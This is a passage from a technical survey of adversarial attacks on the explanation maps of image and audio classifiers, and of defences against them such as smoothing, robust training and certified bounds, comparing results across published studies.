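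This happens even in a linear model, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x$. Setting pixel $i$ to zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$, so the test favours gradient times input. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel changes the score by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the pixel's value, so the test favours plain gradient saliency. A pixel with a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1 matters less than one with a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9 when pixels are set to zero, but twice as much when noise is added.

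Picard and colleagues found that fillings that remove more information from an image also push it further from ordinary data. Using another network to fill in a plausible background didn't solve the problem. They had more success with an artificial image designed to produce no activity in the layer before the classifier's output. The early steps, when the images were still fairly normal, accounted for 80 per cent of the deletion score, so the test is probably more trustworthy for a small region than for a large one.

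Ju and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a removal test is itself a way of assigning relevance. Comparing it with a map therefore measures agreement between two methods, neither of which provides the ground truth. By changing how they removed words, they could make any of three explanation methods score best.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) warns that deletion can also reward the shape of the removed region instead of its content. For example, a square hole in the middle of a photograph might resemble a window or a screen. Removing squares of the same size from other places would help separate the effect of the shape from the effect of the lost evidence.

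Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, show how much such controls can change the conclusion. They tested 17 kinds of map on networks that detect AI-generated photographs, and asked whether removing the highlighted areas lowered the score more than removing areas chosen by a random map. No map beat the random one on a detector that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, but 12 of the 17 did on a better detector. These tests filled the removed areas with blur. Using the average colour instead on the weaker detector turned an advantage into a disadvantage for one family of methods. Kuturin and colleagues consider passing the test necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

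Redundant evidence creates the opposite error, in which the score stays high although the network uses the region. In the two-pixel network at (1.00, 1.01), blacking out pixel 1 doesn't change the output, and blacking out pixel 2 lowers it by only 0.01, so neither pixel seems to matter when tested alone. Blacking out both lowers the output to zero.

*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a real case in a network that identifies plant diseases from photographs of leaves. Removing the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered the score more slowly than removing random pixels. The average height of the score curve was 0.356 for Grad-CAM and 0.225 for random removal. The paper attributes this to signs of disease covering the whole leaf, so that plenty remain after one compact area is removed. Random removal also damages the texture everywhere, which may exaggerate the difference.

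A large fall in the score is better evidence than a small one. If removing the emptied region lowers the score much more than removing equal squares elsewhere, and does so with several fillings, the network very probably uses that region. If the score hardly falls, the experimenter must also remove the region together with other likely evidence before concluding that the map is right.

### Did the network switch to different evidence?

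Removal tests measure only the output, and a network can reach the same output in different ways. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, demonstrated this for insertion, which starts with a blank image and adds pixels in order of relevance. They searched directly for maps with the highest insertion scores, then switched off the channels (feature detectors) that had supported the classification of the intact image. These maps kept 79 per cent of their score on VGG16 and 82 per cent on ResNet-50, while the established methods in the comparison kept 36 to 46 per cent. The network was classifying the partly blank images correctly mainly through features it hadn't needed for the original image.

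The same could happen when an experimenter removes an emptied region. The score might stay high because the network uses other evidence instead, even though it used the region while the image was intact.

Zhang and McMillan's check could be adapted to region erasure, although they didn't test it on attacked images. An experimenter would find the channels that support the class in the original image, switch them off for both the original and the altered image, and compare how far the class score falls. Similar falls would suggest that the network still uses the same features. A much smaller fall for the altered image would suggest that the attack changed which features the network uses, as well as the explanation map.

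The check has its own limits. Switching off channels can create unnatural states inside the network, just as a black square creates an unnatural image. The result also depends on the layer and on how the channels are chosen. On a transformer, a version of the check that masks image patches failed to distinguish the artificial maps from those of two established methods. Zhang and McMillan therefore present their measures as a way to rank methods rather than certify them.

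A channel also responds to a feature anywhere in the image, so this check can't show whether the evidence has moved within the image. Wang and Lu's method of replacing internal values at one location could show this if applied in an early layer, before the information has spread. But it requires a matching picture without the region's content. Wang and Lu could make such pictures because their datasets consist of objects pasted onto separate backgrounds. For an ordinary photograph, the experimenter would again have to decide what to put in the region's place.

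## Which explanation methods lose least under attack?

No explanation method loses least in every study. In the blank-square test on VGG16, guided backpropagation kept only 2 per cent of the relevance in the square, but it was more robust than four other methods to a later attack on the same network. That attack was designed to make each map resemble another image's map. Most comparisons of explanation methods use attacks with that goal, or attacks designed to change the map as much as possible. These comparisons give only indirect evidence about region erasure, because a map can change a lot while a particular region keeps its relevance.

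### The first comparisons

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues compared gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, a compact ImageNet classifier. They ran the top-k and mass-centre attacks on 512 correctly classified images, changing each pixel by at most 8, and measured the top-1,000 intersection, the Spearman correlation and the centre-of-mass shift. Integrated gradients changed least on all three measures. Both attacks changed the explanations far more than random noise did, though even the noise displaced most of the top 1,000 pixels.

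Integrated gradients may have this advantage because it averages gradients over points on the line from a baseline to the image. If the attacker changes the image by $\delta$, the point a tenth of the way from the baseline to the image moves by only $\delta/10$, and the points move by $\delta/2$ on average. But in the two-pixel network, the integrated gradients map still reverses completely.

Ghorbani and colleagues also found that integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 maps survived better than the ImageNet maps, which fits their prediction that larger images are more fragile. But the CIFAR-10 test used a different network. It also used the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, so the overlap expected by chance was about 10 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for ImageNet.

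Two years later, Dombrowski and colleagues ran target-map attacks on six methods, using VGG-16 and 100 images per method. The methods were gradient saliency, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before an ordinary backward pass. Each target was the map of another randomly chosen image. For all six methods, the altered maps closely resembled their targets by structural similarity, Pearson correlation and mean squared error. Gradient saliency was about as easy to manipulate on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 as on VGG-16.

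Dombrowski and colleagues didn't rank the methods, and a ranking based on their results would be unreliable because they tuned the attack separately for each method. The learning rate for integrated gradients, for example, was 25 times that for LRP. The experiment shows that a well-equipped attacker could manipulate all six methods, but not which would be hardest to manipulate with equal effort.

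### Attackers who can only send queries

These attacks need the network's gradients, which an outsider usually can't compute. Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, assumed a weaker attacker who can submit an image and receive the class probabilities and the attribution map. Their attack, AttaXAI, has the same goal as Dombrowski and colleagues' and almost the same loss, but estimates the direction of each step from random trials:

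1. Make $\lambda$ copies of the current image $\hat x$ and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. Call the noisy copies $z_1, \dots, z_\lambda$.
2. Submit every copy and compute its loss $\mathcal{L}(z_k)$ from the returned map and probabilities.
3. Estimate the gradient of the loss as
$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} \mathcal{L}(z_k)\, \frac{z_k - \hat x}{\sigma^2}$$
and move the image in the opposite direction.

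This search can work with ReLUs because the random copies land on both sides of a bend. In the two-pixel network at (1.01, 1.00), noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves pixel 1 brighter in about 76 per cent of the copies. The average share of pixel 1 is therefore 0.76, and it falls as the attacker darkens that pixel, which gives the search a direction. The estimate is crude for real images because Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries, while an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker couldn't test each value even once.

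The experiments covered five methods: gradient saliency, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT. They used 100 random pairs of images for each combination of method, network and dataset. VGG16 and Inception-v3 classified ImageNet photographs, while VGG16 and MobileNet classified CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Every altered image kept its class.

Guided backpropagation was the most robust method in three of the four settings, and gradient saliency was the least robust in all four. Robustness was judged by the mean squared error between the final map and the attack's target, so a higher error means a more robust method. On VGG16 with ImageNet, guided backpropagation's error was about ten times that of the other methods. But on Inception-v3, guided backpropagation and gradient saliency had the lowest errors of the five methods, so Tamam and colleagues'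 general conclusion that guided backpropagation is the most robust doesn't hold for every network they tested.

More queries brought diminishing returns. On VGG16 with ImageNet, the average error fell from 1.2 billionths after 10,000 queries to 0.79 billionths after 50,000. Meanwhile, the measured change to the image more than tripled, from 0.010 to 0.033. The loss had no term to limit this change.

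Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, removed the search altogether. Their attacker also sees only predictions and maps, but alters the image in a single step:

1. Find the class to which the network gives the second-highest probability, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. Choose the picture that the network most confidently classifies as a cat.
3. Compute the map of the cat picture and select a fraction $k$ of its features with positive relevance, starting with the highest.
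4. Blend the selected pixel values into the dog picture at the same positions, using $\hat x_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar x_i$, where $\bar x$ is the cat picture and $\alpha$ is a small weight.

A blend weight of 0.03 changes a pixel by at most 3 per cent of its range, about the same limit as in Ghorbani and colleagues' attacks. Pesce and colleagues took images from 500 ImageNet classes, made three blends of each and compared the results with Gaussian noise. They measured the total change in the map relative to the original:

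$$\text{change} = \frac{\sum_i |r'_i - r_i|}{\sum_i |r_i|}.$$

The table gives this change for a weak setting ($\alpha = 0.03$, $k = 20$ per cent) and a strong one ($\alpha = 0.09$, $k = 80$ per cent), with the change from noise in brackets. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images.

| Network and setting | Gradient saliency | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
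| ResNet-18, weak | 56% (46%) | 52% (46%) | 49% (42%) |
| ResNet-18, strong | 83% (75%) | 107% (90%) | 99% (83%) |
| ViT-B16, weak | 58% (30%) | 49% (18%) | 89% (41%) |
| ViT-B16, strong | 128% (76%) | 118% (65%) | 172% (105%) |

In one study that used the same attack and measure throughout, the order of the three methods varied with the setting and the model. On ResNet-18, gradient saliency changed most of the three at the weak setting and least at the strong one. DeepLIFT SHAP changed least on ResNet-18 at the weak setting, but by far the most on ViT-B16, a transformer.

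The noise figures also weaken the case that the attack itself caused most of the change on ResNet-18. At the smallest setting, a blend weight of 0.03 and 1 per cent of the features, noise changed the integrated gradients map by 17.5 per cent and the attack by 14.0 per cent. The attack had a much clearer effect on ViT-B16, at least 1.5 times that of noise in every cell of the table. The noisy images resembled the originals slightly more than the attacked ones did, so part of the attack's extra effect may come from a larger change to the image.

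For a map without negative scores whose total stays the same, relevance that moves from one pixel to another counts twice in these percentages, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. A change of 56 per cent then means that 28 per cent of the relevance has moved. Even if all of that came from a region that started with a share of 0.37, like the larger blank square, the region would keep a share of about 0.09, or about a quarter of the original. Under these assumptions, the weak attack on ResNet-18 could not empty such a region in a typical map.

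### Attacks that choose where relevance goes

Some attacks come closer to erasure because the attacker decides which area gains or loses relevance. Ghorbani and colleagues' targeted attack is the earliest example. They used software that divides a picture into coherent patches to mark a cloud in a photograph of a trailer truck. They then moved the focus of all three methods' maps to the cloud, while the network still classified the image as a trailer truck. They reported no averages for this attack because each image requires its own target region.

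Babadi and Karimipour describe a later attack by Huang and colleagues (2023), the focus-shifting attack, which also moves relevance to a region the attacker chooses while preserving the prediction. The attack would erase an object outside that region from the explanation if it moved nearly all the relevance, but the object could keep much of its share of the relevance if the attack only made the chosen region the brightest part of the map.

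In *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models*, Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023) hid the $k$ most relevant features by altering fewer than $k$ features of the input. This is close to erasure, but the hidden features are the brightest ones in the original map and need not form a region. Because the attack alters fewer features than it hides, it leaves some of the hidden ones untouched, so a user can't find the tampering just by inspecting the pixels that went dark.

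Babadi and Karimipour's own gradient-based attack on CLIP targets a concept instead of a region. For example, it might move the explanation map for a picture of a bench towards patches that match the word "ground". In a comparison with ordinary adversarial attacks, the search took 400 steps and changed pixel values by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. They don't say how many images they used in their main tests.

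Babadi and Karimipour's main measure compares the top patches before and after the attack, dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. This ratio, $J$, was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k. If both sets are the same size, the ordinary top-k intersection is $2J/(1+J)$, so roughly 62 to 93 per cent of the top patches remained in the top set. They call the manipulation substantial, but on average it fell far short of erasing the explanations.

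Another experiment by Babadi and Karimipour raises doubts about which part of the attack's loss moved the map. The attack gave a ratio of 0.79 with the full loss and 0.72 without the main term for moving the map. The lower ratio means that the map moved more without that term, but Babadi and Karimipour describe it as barely moving and conclude that the term is essential. The loss still contained another term that pushed patches towards the target concept, which may explain the result.

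They also measured how well an attack works when the attacker and the user have different versions of CLIP. Images made for the largest version, ViT-L/14, gave a ratio of 0.47 on that version but 0.78 and 0.86 on the two smaller ones. Images made for ViT-B/32 carried over better, with ratios of 0.59 and 0.63. An attacker who has to guess the user's network may therefore do much less damage.

### A comparison of networks for sound

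Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026), in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, compared networks instead of explanation methods. The networks detect AI-generated music from a spectrogram, an image of a sound's frequencies over time. Kitłowski and colleagues altered 100 recordings and computed Grad-CAM and LRP maps for each.

They used three attacks, all with access to gradients. The first made the map as different as possible without regard to sound quality. The second, an adaptation of the attack on CLIP, pushed relevance out of the originally bright areas and into a chosen irrelevant region. The third changed the map while penalising noise that a listener could hear. For each recording, they calculated the score

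$$\Big(1 - \frac{C + T}{2}\Big) \times \mathbf{1}[\text{class unchanged}] \times Q,$$

where $C$ is the cosine similarity between the maps, $T$ is the overlap of their top features and $Q$ is the sound quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means a successful attack. They then ranked the nine combinations of network and attack, with lower ranks for more fragile combinations:

- AST, a transformer for spectrograms, had a mean rank of 3.0.
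- VGGish, a convolutional network, had a mean rank of 4.2.
- SpecTTTra, a transformer designed to follow patterns over long stretches of music, had a mean rank of 7.8.

The score includes sound quality, so a network could seem robust only because attacks on it produced more audible noise. This may have contributed to the result for the third attack, which lowered sound quality most for SpecTTTra. It can't easily explain the whole result, since the other two attacks gave similar sound quality for all three networks.

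The second attack resembles region erasure, but Kitłowski and colleagues report only the combined score, which doesn't show how much relevance a region lost. In the 4 by 4 example, both attacks left the centre with 10 per cent of its relevance, but if $T$ is the top four pixels and quality is perfect, the even attack would score 0.65 and the corner attack 0.85.

### The results side by side

The last row gives the July version of the blank-square test, the only comparison here that measured how much relevance a chosen region lost.

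| Study | Methods and network | Attack objective | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Gradient saliency, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients; SqueezeNet | Lower the top pixels or move the centre of mass | Top-1,000 intersection, Spearman correlation, centre shift | Integrated gradients changed least |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Six methods; VGG-16 | Match a target map | Structural similarity, Pearson correlation, squared error | All came close to the target; no ranking |
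| Tamam and colleagues | Five methods; VGG16 | Match a target map, using queries | Squared error from the target | Guided backpropagation resisted most, gradient saliency least |
| Tamam and colleagues | Same five; Inception-v3 | Same | Same | Guided backpropagation and gradient saliency resisted least |
| Pesce and colleagues | Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT SHAP; ResNet-18 and ViT-B16 | Any change, in one step | Total change relative to the original | Order varied with network and strength |
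| Babadi and Karimipour | Patch-and-text map; three versions of CLIP | Move relevance towards another concept | Shared top patches divided by all top patches | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Kitłowski and colleagues | Grad-CAM and LRP; three audio networks | Any change, or movement to a chosen region | Rank of a combined score | AST most fragile, SpecTTTra least |
| Rieger and Hansen | Gradient saliency, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP; VGG16 | Blank the centre | Retained relevance | 6%, 4%, 2% and 1% |

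### Why do the rankings disagree?

Mean squared error gives larger values for methods whose maps have a few bright peaks. For example, the mean squared error between the four-pixel maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) is 0.5. Between the flatter maps (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2), it is only 0.02, although both pairs have the same Pearson correlation.

This may explain part of the good result for guided backpropagation on VGG16. In Rieger and Hansen's target-map attacks on that network, the error fell much further for guided backpropagation than for gradient saliency, so it had probably started much higher. A higher error after an attack could be left over from that higher starting point. Tamam and colleagues noticed a related problem, that a smaller distance from the target didn't always make an attack look more convincing.

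Ranking methods by how much an attack changes them relative to noise can also give a different order. In Pesce and colleagues' weak attack on ViT-B16, integrated gradients changed least in total, by 49 per cent. But noise changed it by only 18 per cent, so the attack had 2.8 times the effect of noise, the highest ratio of the three methods. On this evidence, a user who worries about accidental disturbances might prefer integrated gradients, but it was less stable under the attack than under noise.

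A method that resists a weak attack may fail against a stronger one. Guided backpropagation did well on VGG16 when the attacker had 50,000 queries, but Dombrowski and colleagues, who had full access to gradients, made its maps on the same network closely resemble the target maps. Computation per step also matters, since an attacker with a fixed amount of computing time can take fewer steps against integrated gradients than against gradient saliency.

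Only a proof can rule out a stronger attack. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies smoothed versions of 12 attribution methods against small changes to the image.

The same explanation method can be relatively robust on one network and fragile on another, as guided backpropagation was on VGG16 and Inception-v3. Robust predictions don't guarantee robust maps. Pesce and colleagues' strong attack changed confidence by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points on ViT-B16 and 7 to 9 on ResNet-18, yet the maps changed more on ViT-B16 for all three explanation methods.

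In the audio results, the most fragile and the most robust of the three networks were both transformers, so transformers do not always have more fragile maps than convolutional networks. Training also matters. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links steadier gradient maps to flatter solutions, meaning trained weights that can change slightly without much effect on the training loss. Two networks with the same architecture could therefore differ in how well their explanations survive.

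The input also matters. Kitłowski and colleagues found that dense recordings, such as rock and electronic music, were easier to attack than sparse classical or acoustic ones. Loud, busy passages can mask more noise, so the attacker can make larger changes before a listener notices.

Some of the difference comes from the explanation method, but a single name, such as LRP, may cover versions that differ in stability. *Playing the network backward* (2026) scores several methods for stability, with lower scores meaning steadier maps. Gradient saliency averaged 1.07. One version of LRP, which adds a constant to the denominator of the propagation rule, was almost as unstable at 0.98. Another version, which mixes several rules and gives extra weight to positive contributions, scored 0.49, lower than SmoothGrad's 0.60. The choice of LRP rule therefore mattered more than the choice between LRP and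 the plain gradient.

The ranking also depends on what the attacker can change. When the attacker altered the network instead of the image, Grad-CAM was easier to fool than LRP. The blank-square test measured erasure directly, but it had no fixed limit on the change to the image and no noise baseline, so its ranking of methods is also provisional.

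## How far do smoothing, robust training and guarantees protect a region?

Attacks that alter the image work because the gradient can change direction sharply between two nearly identical images. Smoothing and robust training make it change more gradually, which makes explanation maps harder to alter, but a better attack might still succeed. Only a mathematical guarantee can rule that out, and the published guarantees either cover only very small changes to the image or depend on an assumption that sometimes fails.

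### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019 and called beta-smoothing, changes only how the user computes the map. The user copies the network, replaces every ReLU in the copy with a softplus with a small $\beta$, and computes the map from the copy. A $\beta$ of about 1 worked well in their experiments. Attackers also use a softened copy, but with a $\beta$ of 10 to 100 so that it stays close to the real network.

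In the two-pixel network, the softened share of pixel 1 is $1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)})$. The attack moves the image from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01), so the retained relevance is

$$R = \frac{1+e^{-0.01\beta}}{1+e^{0.01\beta}} = e^{-0.01\beta}.$$

| $\beta$ | Share of pixel 1 before | Share after | Retained relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 37% |
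| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.005% |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0% |

With $\beta = 1$ the attack has almost no effect, but at (1.01, 1.00) the map gives the two pixels nearly equal relevance, although the real network responds only to pixel 1. That may be the more useful answer, since either pixel alone would give nearly the same output. The softened map is harder to defend at (1.5, 1.0), where pixel 1 is clearly larger but gets only 62 per cent of the relevance.

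SmoothGrad has a similar effect, because averaging over noisy copies of the image also rounds off the bend. For a network with a single unit, $g(x) = \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x)$, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods can give exactly the same map:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta/\|w\|}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{(e^{\beta\epsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\epsilon/2})^2}.$$

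Here $\epsilon$ is a random shift of the image along the direction of $w$, and $g_{\beta/\|w\|}$ is the same network with the ReLU replaced by a softplus of sharpness $\beta/\|w\|$. The gradient of the ReLU network is $w$ when the unit is on and zero when it is off, so its average over the noise is $w$ times the probability that the unit is on. For noise with the density $p_\beta$, this probability follows the derivative of softplus, an S-shaped curve.

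The density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about $1.74/\beta$, so SmoothGrad's usual noise gives nearly the same result. In the two-pixel network, normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each pixel gives pixel 1 a share of 0.53 before the attack and 0.47 after it, much like a softplus with $\beta = 12$. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, but the two kinds of map looked similar in those networks.

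Smoothing can undo an attack designed for the unsmoothed map. Dombrowski and colleagues lowered $\beta$ and recovered the original explanation for every method they tried. An attacker who expects smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, so the researchers also ran 100 such target-map attacks, with $\beta = 0.8$ for beta-smoothing and 10 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. The smoothed maps generally ended further from their targets than the ordinary maps did, although the changes to the images were as large or slightly larger. Beta-smoothing and SmoothGrad did about equally well, but beta-smoothing needs only one forward and one backward pass.

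Part of this advantage may come from running the attack for fewer steps. For five of the six explanation methods, the listed settings use fewer steps on the beta-smoothed map than on the ordinary map, usually 500 instead of 1,500.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, found smaller gains on CIFAR-10. They averaged each map over 300 random points within a distance of 0.5 from the image, and attacked the averaged map directly. On an ordinary network, the top-k intersection rose from 0.34 to 0.39 for gradient saliency and from 0.47 to 0.53 for integrated gradients. On two of the three robustly trained networks, smoothing lowered the intersection slightly. But the smoothing was gentle. A distance of 0.5 spread over 3,072 pixel values typically shifts each value by 0.9 per cent of the pixel range, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent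 recommended in the original SmoothGrad paper.

Lim, Lee and Kim (2021), in *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, smooth the explanation in another way. Their method, RelEx, searches for a mask $m$ that gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 and works for many noisy copies $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the image at once. It minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log f_c(m \odot x_i) \;+\; \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_i \log\big(1 - f_c((1-m)\odot x_i)\big),$$

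where $f_c$ is the probability of the class and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term rewards a mask that preserves the class, the second keeps the mask small, and the third requires the class to disappear when only the pixels outside the mask remain.

Attacks on RelEx produced no successful images, so Lim and colleagues tested it on images they had designed to fool other methods. The network still recognised the original class in almost every masked image. But the rank correlation between the masks before and after the attack was no better than for other explanation methods, so the masks moved about as much as other maps. A user worried about an emptied region would care more about this movement than about whether the network still recognised the class.

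Such a mask may also create evidence rather than find it. On CIFAR-10 pictures from a single class, RelEx found masks that raised the network's score for each of the ten classes close to 1.

### Does a smoothed map explain the right network?

A beta-smoothed map is the exact explanation of a modified network, with softplus units in place of ReLUs, that nobody uses to classify. The modified network can be much less accurate than the original. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* made this replacement in a trained ResNet-50 and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing. The modified network's maps hardly changed under attack, but they explained a network that could no longer recognise the images. A sharper softplus would reduce accuracy less but also give less protection.

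Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, turned this objection into a quantity, the explanation gap:

$$\mathcal{G}(f, \tilde f) = \int \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\|^2\, dx.$$

Here $f$ is the real network and $\tilde f$ is the smoother one that the method in effect explains. For most methods nobody can write $\tilde f$ down, so the gap between $f$ and $\tilde f$ was measured indirectly, as the difference in average spatial frequency between the method's map and the plain gradient map. A grainier map has a higher frequency.

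On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, the plain gradient map had a frequency of 0.390 (in units of one ten-thousandth) and SmoothGrad 0.286, a gap of 0.104. The gap was 0.097 for Grad-CAM, 0.090 for guided backpropagation, and below 0.01 for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP. The gap measures how much a method smooths, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two equally grainy maps have no gap even if one highlights the dog and the other the grass.

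Someone who uses SmoothGrad can reply that its map is the exact gradient of the class score averaged over noisy copies of the image. This average may be the right thing to explain if the user cares about the network's behaviour around the image rather than at one point, but it is not the score that the network used to classify the image.

The more complete solution is to use the smooth network for classification as well. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a network with softplus units from the start, at $\beta = 0.9$. Its plain gradient map had a frequency of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad's on the ReLU network. The gap is zero by definition because the network being explained is also the one that classifies.

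### Training a network to have steadier maps

Dombrowski and colleagues took this approach in their 2020 follow-up. They trained networks with softplus units, added weight decay, which keeps the weights small, and penalised the Hessian directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \zeta \sum_x \|H(x)\|_F^2.$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per pixel value, which is too slow for training, so they estimated its size by drawing a random vector $v$ and measuring how fast the gradient changes in that direction. The average of $\|Hv\|^2$ over many vectors equals $\|H\|_F^2$, and each draw adds only one backward pass.

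A test on CIFAR-10 compared maps before and after adding noise of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range. Using all three measures together raised the average Pearson correlation between the maps from 0.32 to 0.73 for gradient saliency, from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for LRP. Moderate settings reduced accuracy only slightly, but strong weight decay reduced it drastically. The test used random noise, so these results are not evidence about directed attacks.

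Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, trained against a directed attack. Their idea is that the altered image looks like the original, so if each image's gradient map resembles the image, the two maps must resemble each other. Writing $g_c$ for the gradient of the correct class's score, they prove

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \|g_c(x+\delta) - g_c(x)\| \;\le\; 2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\|g_c(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \epsilon.$$

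The right-hand side is small when the gradient stays close to the image, but it can be far larger than the left-hand side. For example, a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the left-hand side is zero no matter how little the gradient resembles the image.

Their loss compares the image with two gradients, one for the correct class and one for the highest-scoring wrong class $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g_c, x) - d(g_j, x)\big)\Big),$$

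where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. The loss falls when the correct class's gradient looks more like the image than the wrong class's gradient does. For each batch of images, training has two stages. It first searches for small changes to the images that make this loss as high as possible, then adjusts the weights to lower both this loss and the ordinary classification loss on the changed images.

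They tested the networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on integrated gradients. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, GTSRB of traffic signs, and Flower of flowers.

| Dataset | Top-k intersection, ordinary training | Top-k intersection, robust training | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.3% | 92.9% | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| SVHN | 60.4% | 61.4% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
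| GTSRB | 68.7% | 92.0% | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| Flower | 38.2% | 79.8% | 93.9% | 93.2% |

The gain on CIFAR-10 was large, but accuracy fell by more than five points. On SVHN the intersection hardly changed, though a rank correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.73. Ordinary adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the same label under attack, reached 69.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better than the new method on Flower, with 80.8 per cent.

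Making the gradient resemble the image is also risky. If the gradient were exactly proportional to the image, a region's share of the map would equal its share of the image's brightness. No small change could empty a bright region, but the map would not show anything about what the network used. Singh and colleagues' networks don't reach this extreme, since the loss also contrasts the two classes, but stability alone is not enough to tell how close they come to it.

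The 2026 work on implicit regularization gets a similar effect by training with a large learning rate instead of adding a term to the loss. Near a minimum with curvature $\lambda$, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training with a large $\eta$ can settle only where the loss is fairly flat.

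This flatness concerns changes to the weights, not the pixels, but a small change to the pixels affects the first layer in the same way as some small change to its weights. Under several assumptions, including that training has nearly converged, the researchers proved that a larger learning rate also lowers the expected limit on curvature with respect to the image.

The sensitivity score comes from an attack that searches for the largest change in the direction of the gradient map, with a penalty for changing the network's output. The score can reach about 2. The results below are for one convolutional network and one transformer on Imagenette.

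| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth units put in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

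If the penalty for changed outputs is small, a sensitivity of 0.61 means the map turned by about 36 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees. The large learning rate achieved this in the usual training time, while the explicit gradient penalty made training about four times slower. Both also raised accuracy, so making maps steadier doesn't always make a network less accurate.

The attack may underestimate how much the map can change in networks with ReLUs. The researchers computed the map from the logarithm of the class probability, which gives the search a gradient to follow without replacing any ReLU. But that gradient comes from the softmax and contains no information about where the ReLUs bend. A search that replaced the ReLUs with smooth approximations might find larger changes.

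The gains also don't reliably carry over to attention maps, which many people use to explain transformers, and a large learning rate can make those maps more fragile. The researchers trained all their networks from scratch on small datasets and left ImageNet to future work.

Robust training helps only if whoever trains the network wants stable explanation maps. It does not protect someone who downloads an ordinary VGG16, and a company that wants to hide a feature can skip robust training. None of these experiments measured how much relevance a chosen region retained, so the defenses' effect on region erasure can only be inferred from measures of the whole map.

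### What a guarantee means for a region

A guarantee covers every change to the image up to a certain size, but it usually limits the difference between whole maps, so the user has to work out what it means for a region.

The conversion is simplest for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes at all pixels. For non-negative maps that sum to one, half of this distance is the fraction of relevance that has moved, and a region can't gain or lose more than that. Therefore

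$$|s' - s| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|m' - m\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \ge 1 - \frac{\|m'-m\|_1}{2s}.$$

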